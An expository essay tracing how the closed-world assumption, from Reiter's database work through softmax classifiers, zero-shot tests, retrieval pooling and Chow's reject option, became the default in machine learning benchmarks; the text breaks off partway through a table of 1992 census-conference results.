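# How the closed-world assumption became the default in machine learning benchmarks

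## What the closed-world assumption is, and the parts of a benchmark

A benchmark in machine learning is a shared task with fixed test data and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A typical benchmark for image recognition consists of a list of classes (cat, dog, teapot and so on), a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into those classes, and a rule for counting how often a program picks the right one. Most such benchmarks rest on the closed-world assumption, which is that every test photograph belongs to a class on the list, that the photographs come from the same source as the ones the program learned from, and that the program has to answer every time. Under this assumption, the benchmark's classes, data and answers stand in for everything the program could encounter.

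In use, the program also receives inputs that fit none of its categories. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs will sooner or later receive a picture of a fox, and it will label the fox a cat or a dog. That error hardly matters in a photo album, but it matters more when a program reads medical scans and the patient has a disease that isn't one of its categories.

The term comes from 1970s database research. This section starts with the original definition because it is much more explicit than anything in machine learning about what one has to believe to use the assumption.

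### The term's origin in databases

The definition comes from Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, usually cited as 1978, when it appeared in print), Reiter asked how a program should answer questions from a store of facts. He gives the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. It might record that Air Canada flight 203 connects Toronto and Vancouver. If somebody asks whether Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, and the database has no such entry, Reiter concludes that it does not, as most people would from a printed timetable.

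The general rule is that if the database yields no proof of a fact, the program takes the fact to be false. Write $DB$ for the stored statements, and let $N$ be the set of all negations that the rule adds:

$$N = \{\neg P(c) : DB \nvdash P(c)\}$$

Here $P$ is any property or relation in the database, $c$ is any individual or group of individuals to which it could apply, and $\nvdash$ means "does not prove". Under the closed-world assumption, an answer can follow from $DB$ and $N$ together, but under the open-world assumption it must follow from $DB$ alone, so a fact that the database neither proves nor refutes stays unknown.

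In a second example of Reiter's, a school has four teachers (a, b, c, d) and three students (A, B, C). The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B, and that c teaches C. If a user asks who does not teach B, the answer on the closed-world reading is c and d. On the open-world reading the program can name nobody, because the database does not rule out that c or d also teaches B. To get such answers under the open-world reading, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts too. In any real domain the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive ones, which is why leaving the negative ones out is attractive.

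Reiter acknowledged that the convention works only if there are "no gaps in our knowledge" of the domain. If the school secretary forgot to enter that d teaches B, the program will report that d does not, and its answer won't show that a record is missing. The convention can also fail when knowledge is partial. Suppose the database records only that a flight leaves from gate 1 or gate 2. It proves neither, so the rule denies both and contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a large class of databases, including plain lists of facts with simple if-then rules. He also proved that every closed-world answer is definite, so only the open-world reading allows an answer like "one of these two, but there is no telling which."

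Four years later, Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, separated out a further assumption that the teaching example had used without stating it. He called it domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. In the example, it follows from the closed-world assumption in his strict sense that d does not teach B, and from domain closure that there is no fifth teacher. The fixed class list of a benchmark is closer to domain closure, but machine learning researchers use "closed world" for both.

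Which of the two readings fits depends on whether the record is complete, and a record can be complete for some kinds of fact and not for others. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a software service that has passed its unit tests, where the record contains nothing about whether anyone approved it for release. If the list of approvals is complete, the service has not been approved, but if the list is incomplete, its approval status is unknown. A "locally closed" reading treats a missing fact as false only if someone has declared the record complete for that kind of fact. *ClosureBench* tests six large language models (the programs behind chatbots) from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta on such cases, and each prompt states which reading applies. It measures how often a model gets a case right under all three readings, using only cases where the right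 answer changes with the reading. One model scored 99%. The other five scored between 18% and 78%, even though their overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 96%. Many of the failures were on locally closed cases, where models often answered "unknown" although the prompt had declared the relevant record complete. A model can therefore have high overall accuracy and still often fail to apply the reading it was given.

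### Hewitt and de Jong's objection

Reiter thought it was fair to assume total knowledge in most applications. But in *Open Systems*, Carl Hewitt and Peter de Jong (1982) expected computing to come to depend on many sub-systems that separate groups had built for their own purposes and kept changing. These sub-systems would have no common stock of objects and would share only the ability to communicate. In 1983, Hewitt and de Jong concluded that the closed-world assumption's default answers become less realistic as a system grows.

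The airline example shows why. When one company keeps one timetable, a missing flight is good evidence that the flight does not exist. If the timetables of a hundred companies are combined, and each company updates its own differently, a missing flight may only mean that one company's file is out of date. The inference is the same in both cases, but it depends on the timetable being complete, and the combined timetable cannot be assumed to be complete. Hewitt's objection is somewhat ironic, because Reiter had named Hewitt's own programming language, PLANNER, as one in which "not" already meant "not provable".

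The objection applies more strongly to machine learning than to databases. An airline can make its timetable complete because it decides which flights exist. People who collect photographs for a dataset can't control what will later appear in front of a camera.

### How the idea carries over to machine learning

In a database, the closed-world assumption is a rule that someone chose and wrote down, but in machine learning it is usually implicit in the form of the program's output. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, calls it the most common assumption in training a model. He defines a closed set as a fixed list of classes that covers both the training and test data, with the assumption that no other classes exist. Training a model only on cats and dogs, for example, implicitly assumes that the world contains only cats and dogs.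 An open set includes both known classes, which the system learned to name, and unknown classes, which it did not learn but which may appear in use. The number of unknown classes is unlimited, so nobody can list them all.

A closed-set test contains only known classes, while an open-set test also contains unknown ones. The survey *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) defines the closed world more broadly, to include the assumption that the distribution of the data is known and fixed. This assumption can fail even when every class is known. For example, a program trained on photographs of dogs may fail to recognize drawings of dogs.

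Boult and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, locate the assumption in the classifier itself, the classifier being the program that assigns inputs to classes. If it gives every input to one of its training classes, it keeps the closed-world assumption, whatever its designers may have intended. They argue that Bayes' theorem does the same when one applies it over a fixed set of classes. The theorem gives the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class $c$:

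$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(x \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

The numerator multiplies how likely such an input is within class $c$ by how common the class is. The denominator adds up the same product for all $K$ classes on the list. This builds in the closed-world assumption, because the probabilities of the listed classes must sum to one, leaving none for any other possibility.

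In the fox example, suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, and that the picture's likelihood is one in a million for a dog and one in a billion for a cat. Both likelihoods are low enough to suggest that the animal is neither. But the formula uses only their ratio, a thousand to one, so the classifier reports a dog with 99.9% probability.

Low confidence is therefore a poor guide to unfamiliarity, or as Boult and colleagues put it, "uncertain is not unknown". A program can have low confidence about an input whose class is on the list, such as a blurred picture of a cat, and high confidence about one whose class is not. In a small experiment, Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty was very low for some of the garments. Boult and colleagues also doubt the old remedy of adding a "background" class for everything of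 no interest.

### The four parts of a benchmark

A benchmark can close the world in four places: the class list, the data split, the score and the ranking.

The **class list** is the most visible part of a benchmark. In ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, it has 1,000 entries and covers more than 1.2 million images. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes the classes as mutually exclusive, meaning that no image belongs to more than one, with a model predicting a probability for each class. The closed-world assumption is that every image belongs to at least one of the listed classes, and it usually goes unstated.

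A benchmark also has a **data split**. Researchers train a system on one portion of the data and score it on another, the test split, which they hold back during training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The definition of a benchmark in *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) requires a standard split without overlaps and a bounded dataset that nobody adds to afterwards unless the rules allow it. Testing on held-back data shows when a system has merely memorised its training examples, and a fixed dataset makes results comparable.

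The split can bring with it the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that each example comes from the same source and no example affects which one comes next, as when one draws marbles from an urn and puts each back. The error rate on the test is a fair estimate of the error rate in use if the test examples and the inputs in use all come from the same source, but there is no such guarantee if the inputs in use come from a different one. A later section explains how researchers came to draw both the training and test sets from a single pool.

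The **score** turns the system's answers into a number, most simply the share of inputs it answers correctly. Leaving an input unanswered earns nothing, while a random guess among 1,000 classes is right about once in a thousand times. Guessing never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, so a system designed only to score highly should always answer. Scoring this way assumes that every input has an answer and that a wrong answer is no worse than none.

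The last part is the **ranking**, in the form of a public leaderboard. *LEGOBench* (2024) defines a leaderboard by a dataset, a task and a metric, and the entries are methods with their scores. It collects leaderboards covering 3,666 datasets and 1,660 tasks from one online catalogue. The average leaderboard had six entries, while the one for ImageNet had 863. A ranking carries the assumption that the system with the best score on this dataset and metric is also the better system elsewhere. This assumption matters because, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous result on a relevant benchmark. In the preface to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt describes competition on leaderboards as the main way the field has advanced.

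A tester can relax one of these assumptions and keep the others. For example, the tester can use test images from a different hospital but keep the same list of diseases, or reward a system for declining to answer even though every input still belongs to a known class.

### What a closed-set test cannot measure

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs from known classes. In use, 5% of the inputs belong to unknown classes, and the classifier must always answer. Every answer it gives to an unknown-class input is then wrong, because the right one is not available to it. Out of 10,000 inputs:

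| | Inputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 9,500 | 95 |
| Unknown classes | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 595 |

The true error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%, about six times the test figure. If $e$ is the error rate on known classes and $u$ is the share of inputs in use that belong to unknown classes, the true rate is $(1-u)e + u$. A closed-set test measures only $e$. A larger test set estimates $e$ more precisely but gives no information about $u$, because it contains no unknown-class inputs. If $u$ were 20%, the same classifier would err on 20.8% of inputs, with the same test result.

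The formula also shows that a better test score can do little to reduce errors in use. If researchers halve the error on known classes to 0.5%, a large advance on the leaderboard, the error rate in use falls only from 5.95% to 5.475%.

A closed-set leaderboard can even rank the wrong system first. Suppose a second classifier can flag unfamiliar inputs. It catches 80% of the inputs from unknown classes, but it also flags some from known classes by mistake, and counting those as errors brings its error rate on known classes to 2%. In use, with 5% of inputs coming from unknown classes, it errs on 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9% of inputs, about half the rate of the first classifier. It makes fewer errors than the first whenever more than about 1.2% of inputs come from unknown classes. On a closed-set leaderboard, it ranks below the first because its error rate on known classes is twice as high.

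## How the fixed list of classes became standard

A fixed list of classes causes no problems as long as every input belongs to one of them. This was nearly true for the first recognition programs, which were built to read letters and digits, because everyone agrees on the full set of characters. Researchers later used the same format for photographs of objects, even though nobody can list every kind of object.

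### Letters and digits

Early researchers assumed a closed list of classes when they defined recognition. Unger (1959), in *Pattern Detection and Recognition*, defined it as identifying a figure "known to belong to one of a finite set of classes". He used "detection" for picking out figures with a specified form from an arbitrary set. Only detection allows for figures that are none of the things sought. Marill and Green (1960), in *Statistical Recognition Functions and the Design of Pattern Recognizers*, likewise described a "categorizer" that assigns every input to one of a finite number of categories.

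A fixed list had practical advantages. The National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition*, a 1961 survey by Mary Elizabeth Stevens, found that machines for "closed vocabularies" of 20 to 200 characters needed simpler logic and often ran faster than general-purpose ones. Buyers could also ensure that the list was complete. American banks were adopting characters printed in magnetic ink, so their machines had to read only the characters the banks had agreed on.

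Nobody controls handwriting to that degree, but the programs that read it still chose from a fixed list. In *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, Bledsoe and Browning (1959) projected each character onto a grid of 150 photocells, which they grouped at random into 75 pairs. Each cell was either dark or light, so each pair had four possible states. During training, the program recorded which states each pair had taken for each of 36 characters. To read a new character, it counted how many pairs matched a state recorded for each of the 36. It chose the one with the highest count and broke ties arbitrarily. A scribble would therefore still receive one of the 36 names, even if its best count was far below the maximum of 75. Bledsoe and Browning proposed that a slower program re-examine the character when the winner's margin was too small, but that program would also choose from the list.

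Several laboratories were proposing character-recognition methods at the time, and each had tested only its own. To compare the methods on the same data, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, they collected the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers, 1,800 characters in all. The scanner reduced each character to a 12-by-12 grid of black and white points, and the researchers stored the grids on punched cards.

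Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method read 78.4% of hand-printed characters correctly, averaged over five runs with different random pairings. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, report that Highleyman and Kamentsky got only 19.6% when they repeated the method on their own characters. Bledsoe thought this suspiciously low and asked for the cards. He trained the method on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other 10, and got about 40% right. He blamed the small dataset for the remaining errors and suggested that good performance might take 1,000 alphabets. The method thus had three very different scores, although it chose among 36 characters each time. The dispute was a good argument for shared data, because scores on different people's handwriting were hard to compare.

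Highleyman then offered the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and wanted a formal standard to be better thought out. The 36 characters don't include lower-case letters or punctuation, which appear on almost any page of text.

Orr and Kang regard the sharing of this dataset as one of three formative moments in the history of benchmarking, but its direct influence was probably limited. Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies may ever have existed, and few people remembered the data by the late 1980s, when benchmarks became common. Later researchers probably arrived at the fixed list of classes independently, because they had inherited the definition of recognition that made it look natural.

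Even with characters, someone has to make sure that every image fits the list of classes. Staff at NIST, the US standards institute, compared each image with its label when they prepared a database of handwritten characters. They relabeled images that belonged to another class and threw out those that belonged to none of the classes. They didn't have time to do this for the test data of their first conference on reading census forms. This cleaning makes sense for comparing methods of telling characters apart, but a machine that reads real forms will also receive smudges and crossings-out.

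### From letters to objects

In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), began sharing a collection of datasets that became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Researchers soon adopted it because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. Aha had chosen a simple format in which each example is a row of attribute values. For a classification task, one column holds the class, and the class list consists of the values that appear in that column.

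The repository's most popular dataset contains measurements of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. The task is to name the species from the lengths and widths of the petals and sepals. The iris genus has about 300 species, and a program trained on this data will assign a flower of any other species to one of these three. The benchmark never counts this as a mistake because it contains no flowers of other species.

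Photographs of objects made the gap much larger. Caltech-101, which Li Fei-Fei, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona released in the early 2000s, had 101 object categories and a folder of miscellaneous background pictures. At first the researchers used that folder to test whether a program could tell pictures of, say, a piano from pictures without one. Later users mostly had the program choose among the categories. Some counted the background folder as a 102nd class, and others dropped it.

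In 2007, Gregory Griffin, Alex Holub and Pietro Perona introduced Caltech-256, the successor to Caltech-101, with a larger "clutter" category specifically to test whether programs could reject background. Researchers who later used the dataset commonly left this category out and reported accuracy on the 256 object categories. Caltech-101 had also included a crude way to test programs on images outside its list of classes, which had similarly fallen out of use. A single accuracy figure for the named categories was simpler to report and compare.

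ImageNet had a closed set of classes because its creators chose the categories before they gathered the pictures. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, and searched the web for pictures of each. They then paid some 49,000 online workers to check whether each picture showed its category. The workers only had to confirm or reject a proposed class, so the creators never had to decide how to label a picture that fitted none. They would have found many such pictures if they had started from a random sample of photographs and asked what each one showed.

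The full collection grew to about 32,000 categories, but "ImageNet" usually means the 1,000-category version from the 2012 competition. Of those 1,000 categories, 118 are dog breeds and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). A model trained on the benchmark can tell apart terriers that most people would confuse, but it has no correct label for a nurse. Hardt and Recht write that the reasons for the exact choice are not entirely clear, although researchers at the time were interested in problems with many similar classes. In *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Solon Barocas, Hardt and Arvind Narayanan call the selection "rather arbitrary" and point out that it limits the labels a trained model can give.

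The choice of classes also affects the score. The *imagenet 1k* page on Hugging Face, a popular download site, lists 50,000 validation images, which are spread evenly over the classes. As a result, 5,900 of the images are of dog breeds and only 150 are of any kind of person. A researcher can therefore raise the score far more by improving results on dogs than on people.

### How softmax forces a choice

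Most modern classifiers end with a calculation called softmax. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, for instance, finished with a softmax over the 1,000 classes. The network first gives each class a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and then divides each result by their total:

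$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, $K$ is the number of classes on the list, and $p_i$ is the probability that the program reports for class $i$. As with Bayes' theorem, the total covers only the listed classes, so their probabilities always sum to one.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, cat and horse, and gives a photograph of a dog the scores 5, 2 and 1. It then gives a photograph of a fox scores exactly ten points lower, −5, −8 and −9, which mark all three classes as very poor matches.

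| Class | Score, dog photo | $e^{z}$ | Probability | Score, fox photo | $e^{z}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 148.41 | 93.6% | −5 | 0.00674 | 93.6% |
| Cat | 2 | 7.39 | 4.7% | −8 | 0.00034 | 4.7% |
| Horse | 1 | 2.72 | 1.7% | −9 | 0.00012 | 1.7% |

Subtracting ten from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it divides every exponential by the same amount, about 22,000, which cancels when each exponential is divided by their total. Softmax keeps the differences between the scores but discards their overall level, which would have held any sign that no class fits. If the scores are the logarithms of the numerators in Bayes' theorem, softmax is Bayes' theorem over a fixed list of classes, with the weakness already described.

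The raw scores may not reveal unfamiliar things either, because the usual training procedure evaluates the network only by its softmax probabilities and doesn't directly train it to give unfamiliar things low scores. A fox might well get a high score for "dog".

The forced choice is older than softmax. Bledsoe and Browning's program already picked the highest of 36 counts, and one variant of their method even scaled the scores to sum to one, "for convenience". But their basic method showed the count out of 75, so a user could see that 30 was a poor match. A softmax classifier reports 93.6% in both cases. That figure looks like a statement about the picture, but it only compares the scores for three words.

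Instead of using softmax, a network can make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and every prediction can be no. Softmax suits tests in which exactly one listed class is always correct, as was true of the main benchmarks.

### Background classes

The obvious fix is to add a "background" or "rubbish" class for everything else. Yann LeCun and colleagues used a version of this in the 1998 paper that introduced the digit benchmark MNIST. One of their training formulas has an extra constant in the denominator, which they interpret as the score of a rubbish class. In the example above, a rubbish class with a fixed score of 0 adds $e^0 = 1$ to each total. The model still classifies the dog photograph as a dog, with 93.0% probability, but it now classifies the fox photograph as rubbish, with 99.3% probability, because the three animals' exponentials for the fox photograph add up to less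 than 0.01.

This works only if the network gives the fox low scores, which it has to learn from examples of things that are not dogs, cats or horses. Unlike the known classes, "everything else" has no common look, so the network learns to separate dogs from whatever other pictures its designers collected. If they collected streets and furniture, the fox still looks more like a dog than like furniture, and the network may well classify it as a dog. A larger collection covers more cases, but some of the unknowns that matter in use are ones that nobody thought of.

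Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They pointed out that a dataset defines an object partly through negative examples, which are pictures that do not contain the object. They trained programs to find an object using one dataset's negative examples, then added negative examples from other datasets to the test. Performance fell noticeably on several datasets. The programs had learned to tell the object apart from one dataset's sample of the "rest of the world".

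LeCun and colleagues wanted their network to reject shapes that are not characters, and they chose its output units partly for that reason. But MNIST contains only digits, so the benchmark's error rate could not measure whether the network rejected such shapes.

### What happened when the list grew

Research on zero-shot learning provides a rare measurement of how much a short list of classes can inflate a system's score. In zero-shot learning, a program must recognize some classes from a description alone. For example, it might learn what stripes and hooves look like from pictures of other animals, and then identify a zebra from the description "striped, with hooves". Classes with training pictures are called seen, and those with only a description are called unseen.

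In the conventional test, every picture comes from an unseen class, and the program chooses only among the unseen classes, so it can't mistake a zebra for a horse if horses are a seen class. In generalized zero-shot learning, the program chooses among all the classes, seen and unseen. Richard Socher and colleagues introduced the idea in 2013, but according to *A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (2020), it started to attract interest only when Wei-Lun Chao and colleagues published *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016).

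Existing methods did much worse with the longer list, often putting pictures from unseen classes into seen ones. Yongqin Xian, Bernt Schiele and Zeynep Akata compared many of them in *Zero-Shot Learning: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2017). On a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, 50 of them unseen, one of the better methods (ALE) identified 54.9% of the unseen birds when it had to choose among those 50 species, but only 23.7% when it could choose among all 200. On a collection of animal photographs, the same change to the list of permitted answers reduced an older method (DAP) from 44.1% to zero.

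Some drop is to be expected, since 200 options are harder than 50. But much of it came from a bias toward the seen classes, as a simple correction shows. Chao and colleagues proposed "calibrated stacking", which subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the score of every seen class before the program picks the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\,\bigl[f_c(x) - \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}(c \in S)\bigr]$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for picture $x$, $S$ is the set of seen classes, and $\mathbf{1}(c \in S)$ is one for a seen class and zero otherwise. In their experiments, this correction beat two methods that first tried to detect whether a picture was novel. *Zero-Shot Learning via Category-Specific Visual-Semantic Mapping* (2017) applied the same correction to another method on the bird data and raised its accuracy in the generalized test from 30.76% to 42.08%, so the program had evidently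 learned more about the unseen birds than its uncorrected results showed.

Even the generalized test is closed, because every unseen class is on the list and has a description. Under either rule, a model would assign one of the 200 species names to a bird that belongs to none of them. The results show that accuracy depends heavily on which wrong answers are available, a choice benchmark designers had usually made without much thought.

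### Where a missing record counts as false

The closed-world assumption in image benchmarks follows from their format. The scoring rules in two other fields state it explicitly, much as Reiter did for databases.

The first of these fields is information retrieval, the study of search engines. A test consists of a collection of documents, a set of queries, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Nobody can judge every document in a collection of hundreds of thousands, so the Text REtrieval Conference, which NIST has run since 1992, has typically used pooling, in which assessors judge only the documents that the participating systems rank highest, often the top 100 from each. The standard measures count every unjudged document as irrelevant.

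Suppose a new system returns ten documents. Assessors have judged six relevant and two irrelevant, but have never seen the other two, which are relevant documents that earlier systems missed. Because the closed-world rule counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, the system scores 60%, although the true share of relevant documents is 80%. Justin Zobel estimated in 1998 that the pools he studied contained at best 50 to 70% of the relevant documents. He still found that comparisons between systems were mostly reliable, because the missing judgments tended to affect all of them alike. Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees later proposed an alternative to the closed-world rule, a measure that ignores unjudged documents.

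Knowledge graphs are even closer to Reiter's databases. They store facts as triples, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). To test a program that predicts missing facts, researchers hide Warsaw and have the program rank every entity in the graph as a possible answer. Every entity ranked above Warsaw counts against the program. This is fair for a birthplace, since a person has only one, but not for a relation such as "has worked with", where many answers can be true. Antoine Bordes and colleagues therefore introduced a "filtered" score in 2013, which removes the other answers that the graph records as true. On a test drawn from Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, their program ranked the hidden answer in its top ten 47.1% of the time with the filtered score, compared with 34.9% without it.

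The filter can remove only recorded facts, so true facts missing from the graph still count as errors. Many are missing. Xin Luna Dong and colleagues reported in 2014 that 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth. In their own work they used a locally closed rule. If the graph gave at least one birthplace for a person, they treated other values as false, and if it gave none, they left the case out. The full closed-world rule is an odd choice here, because these programs are meant to find true facts that the graph does not contain.

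### The critics, and the case for a fixed list

Beyond the problem with negative examples, Torralba and Efros complained more broadly that image datasets that began as attempts to represent the visual world had become "closed worlds unto themselves". To show this, they trained a program to guess which of twelve well-known datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against about 8% for random guessing. If the datasets had all been fair samples of the same visual world, it should have done little better than chance.

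Later critics asked how such datasets gained their authority. Emily Denton and colleagues (2021) traced the history of ImageNet, whose creators hoped to "map out the entire world of objects". According to Orr and Kang's summary of that study, a dataset often becomes a benchmark informally. One team picks it for convenience, the team's method succeeds, and everyone who wants to claim an improvement then has to use the same data. Nobody has to ask whether the class list suits the purpose.

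Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2021) argued that no finite collection can stand for vision or language in general, and that a bigger one only makes the claim of generality sound more plausible. They compared benchmarks presented as general to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are full of oddly sorted objects, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Their argument seems right about ImageNet, which grew to thousands of categories without giving a program any way to report that a picture belongs to none of them.

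Some people who work with ImageNet share this unease. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) notes that methods "live or die" by how often they pick the right label out of 1,000. It calls the task "inherently an odd one" because people seldom reduce what they see to a single number.

The argument for a fixed list is that researchers could not compare results without one. When John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart of the Stanford Research Institute worked on Highleyman's data in the 1960s, their best method had an error rate of 31.7% on all 36 characters and 12% on the ten digits alone. If one laboratory had reported the first figure and another the second, a reader would have taken the same method for two methods of very different quality. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that even when researchers very carefully repeat the procedure used to collect an old test set, the new one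 changes scores too much for useful comparison, so they need to share the data itself as well as the procedure for collecting it.

The need to compare results is a strong argument for a fixed test, but it doesn't justify a closed one. Laboratories can compare their results if they all use the same inputs and the same scoring rule, even if the right answer for some inputs is "none of these". The clutter folder in Caltech-256, for example, was as fixed as the 256 object folders. The drawback of including it was that the score would have depended partly on the creators' choice of clutter. But the score already depended on their choice of objects, and researchers readily accepted that.

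## How the option to refuse an answer dropped out of the score

A test without a "none of these" class can still allow for uncertainty if its scoring rule lets a machine decline to answer. Engineers call this a reject option, and a person usually handles the rejected cases. The engineers who built character readers for banks and post offices thought the option essential, and they reported both rejection and error rates. The results table for MNIST, the digit benchmark that grew out of this work, lists only errors.

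### Chow's rule

In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a machine should refuse to answer. His paper, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), is about reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on documents such as checks. The most serious worry with such a machine is an undetected error. Chow therefore gave each outcome a penalty, highest for a misreading, lower for a refusal and lowest for a correct answer. His general version allows a different penalty for every kind of mistake, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

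The rule is simplest when all mistakes cost the same. Let a correct answer cost 0, an error 1, and a refusal $t$. If the most probable class has probability $P_{\max}$, then answering costs $1 - P_{\max}$ on average, while refusing always costs $t$. The machine should therefore answer only if

$$P_{\max} \geq 1 - t$$

With $t = 0.1$, an error counts as much as ten refusals, and the machine has to be at least 90% sure to answer. Suppose it gives a scrawled digit a 95% probability of being a 4 and a 5% probability of being a 9. Answering "4" has an expected loss of 0.05, half the loss from refusing, so it should answer. If the probabilities are 85% and 15%, the expected loss from answering is 0.15, so it should refuse. Chow proved that if the probabilities are right, no other rule with the same refusal rate makes fewer errors.

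An ordinary accuracy score gives no credit for a blank, so it penalizes a refusal as heavily as a wrong answer, which amounts to setting $t = 1$. With ten digits, the machine already stops refusing at $t = 0.9$, because the most probable of ten classes always has a probability of at least 10%.

### The error-reject curve

The right value of $t$ depends on the user. A bank might want very few errors and accept many refusals, while someone sorting old letters might tolerate more errors to get fewer refusals. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes a system's performance by the whole trade-off between errors and refusals. Each value of $t$ gives a refusal rate and an error rate, and plotting these pairs gives the error-reject curve. The curve normally slopes downward because a machine that refuses more of its doubtful cases makes fewer mistakes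 on the rest.

The curve has a convenient property, which Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell spelled out in a 1972 paper that Agrawala also reprinted. Let $R(t)$ be the share of inputs that the machine refuses at cost $t$, and $E(t)$ the share that it answers wrongly. Then

$$E(t) = -\int_0^t y \, dR(y)$$

Suppose raising $t$ from 0.09 to 0.10 makes the machine answer another 2% of its inputs. Each of these extra answers has a 9 to 10% chance of being wrong, so the error rate rises by about 0.19 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without labeled test data.

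This works only if the machine's probabilities are accurate. When Fukunaga and Kessell estimated them from small samples in simulations, the formula drastically underestimated the errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In practice, engineers often skipped probabilities and had the machine refuse to answer whenever some score it produced was too low.

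### Postal digits

In the late 1980s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories were training neural networks to read handwritten zip codes from US mail. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner et al., 1988) described a system that rejected a small percentage of digits as unclassifiable and made very few errors on the rest. A year later, the abstract of *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser et al., 1989) reported both a 1% error rate and a rejection rate of about 9%.

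The raw error rate, 3.4%, appears only in the body of the paper. LeCun and colleagues explained that users in a realistic application care less about that number than about how many digits the machine must reject to reach a given accuracy. Their network had ten outputs, one per digit, and it answered only if the highest output was above one threshold, the second highest was below another, and the gap between them was large enough.

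The published numbers are enough to estimate how much the refusals helped. The test set had 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits, and all of the roughly 92 errors were on handwritten ones. Rejecting 9% of the handwritten digits removes about 181 of them and leaves about 18 errors. If a refusal counts as a tenth of an error, the total falls from 92 to about 36. Refusing lowers the total as long as each refusal counts as less than about 0.4 errors, even though the network would have read more than half of the rejected digits correctly.

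The 9% is a best case, because LeCun and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at results on the test set. Many of the errors also had causes outside the network. About half came from mistakes in splitting the zip codes into single digits, and another quarter came from wrong labels in the test data.

### The 1992 census conference

The US Census Bureau had heard for almost three decades that machines would soon be able to read handwriting. The Bureau and NIST sponsored a comparison of systems to check this claim, which *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes. Twenty-nine organizations signed up, and 26 returned results, covering more than 45 systems. Each organization received the same disc of about 85,000 images of single characters.

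The instructions made refusals part of the test. Along with its answers, each entrant had to send either a confidence value for every character or files listing the characters it would reject. A confidence value is a number that orders the answers by how reliable the system expects them to be. With these numbers, the organizers could set any threshold they liked and draw the curve themselves. They defined the rejection rate as the share of all characters that a system rejected, and the error rate as the share of the accepted characters that it got wrong. (Chow had counted errors as a share of all inputs, which gives slightly lower figures.)

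A person classified the first 10,000 digits at about two per second and got 1.57% wrong. OCRSYS, a system from a Pennsylvania company, matched this with an error rate of 1.56% on all the digits. No other entry in the main results got below 3%, so OCRSYS would have easily won on a leaderboard that ranks systems by errors alone.

Its error-reject curve was much worse than the others'. Wilkinson and colleagues fitted a formula to each system's results. The error rates below come from the fits for OCRSYS and for AEG, a German entrant.

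| Digits rejected | OCRSYS error rate | AEG error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

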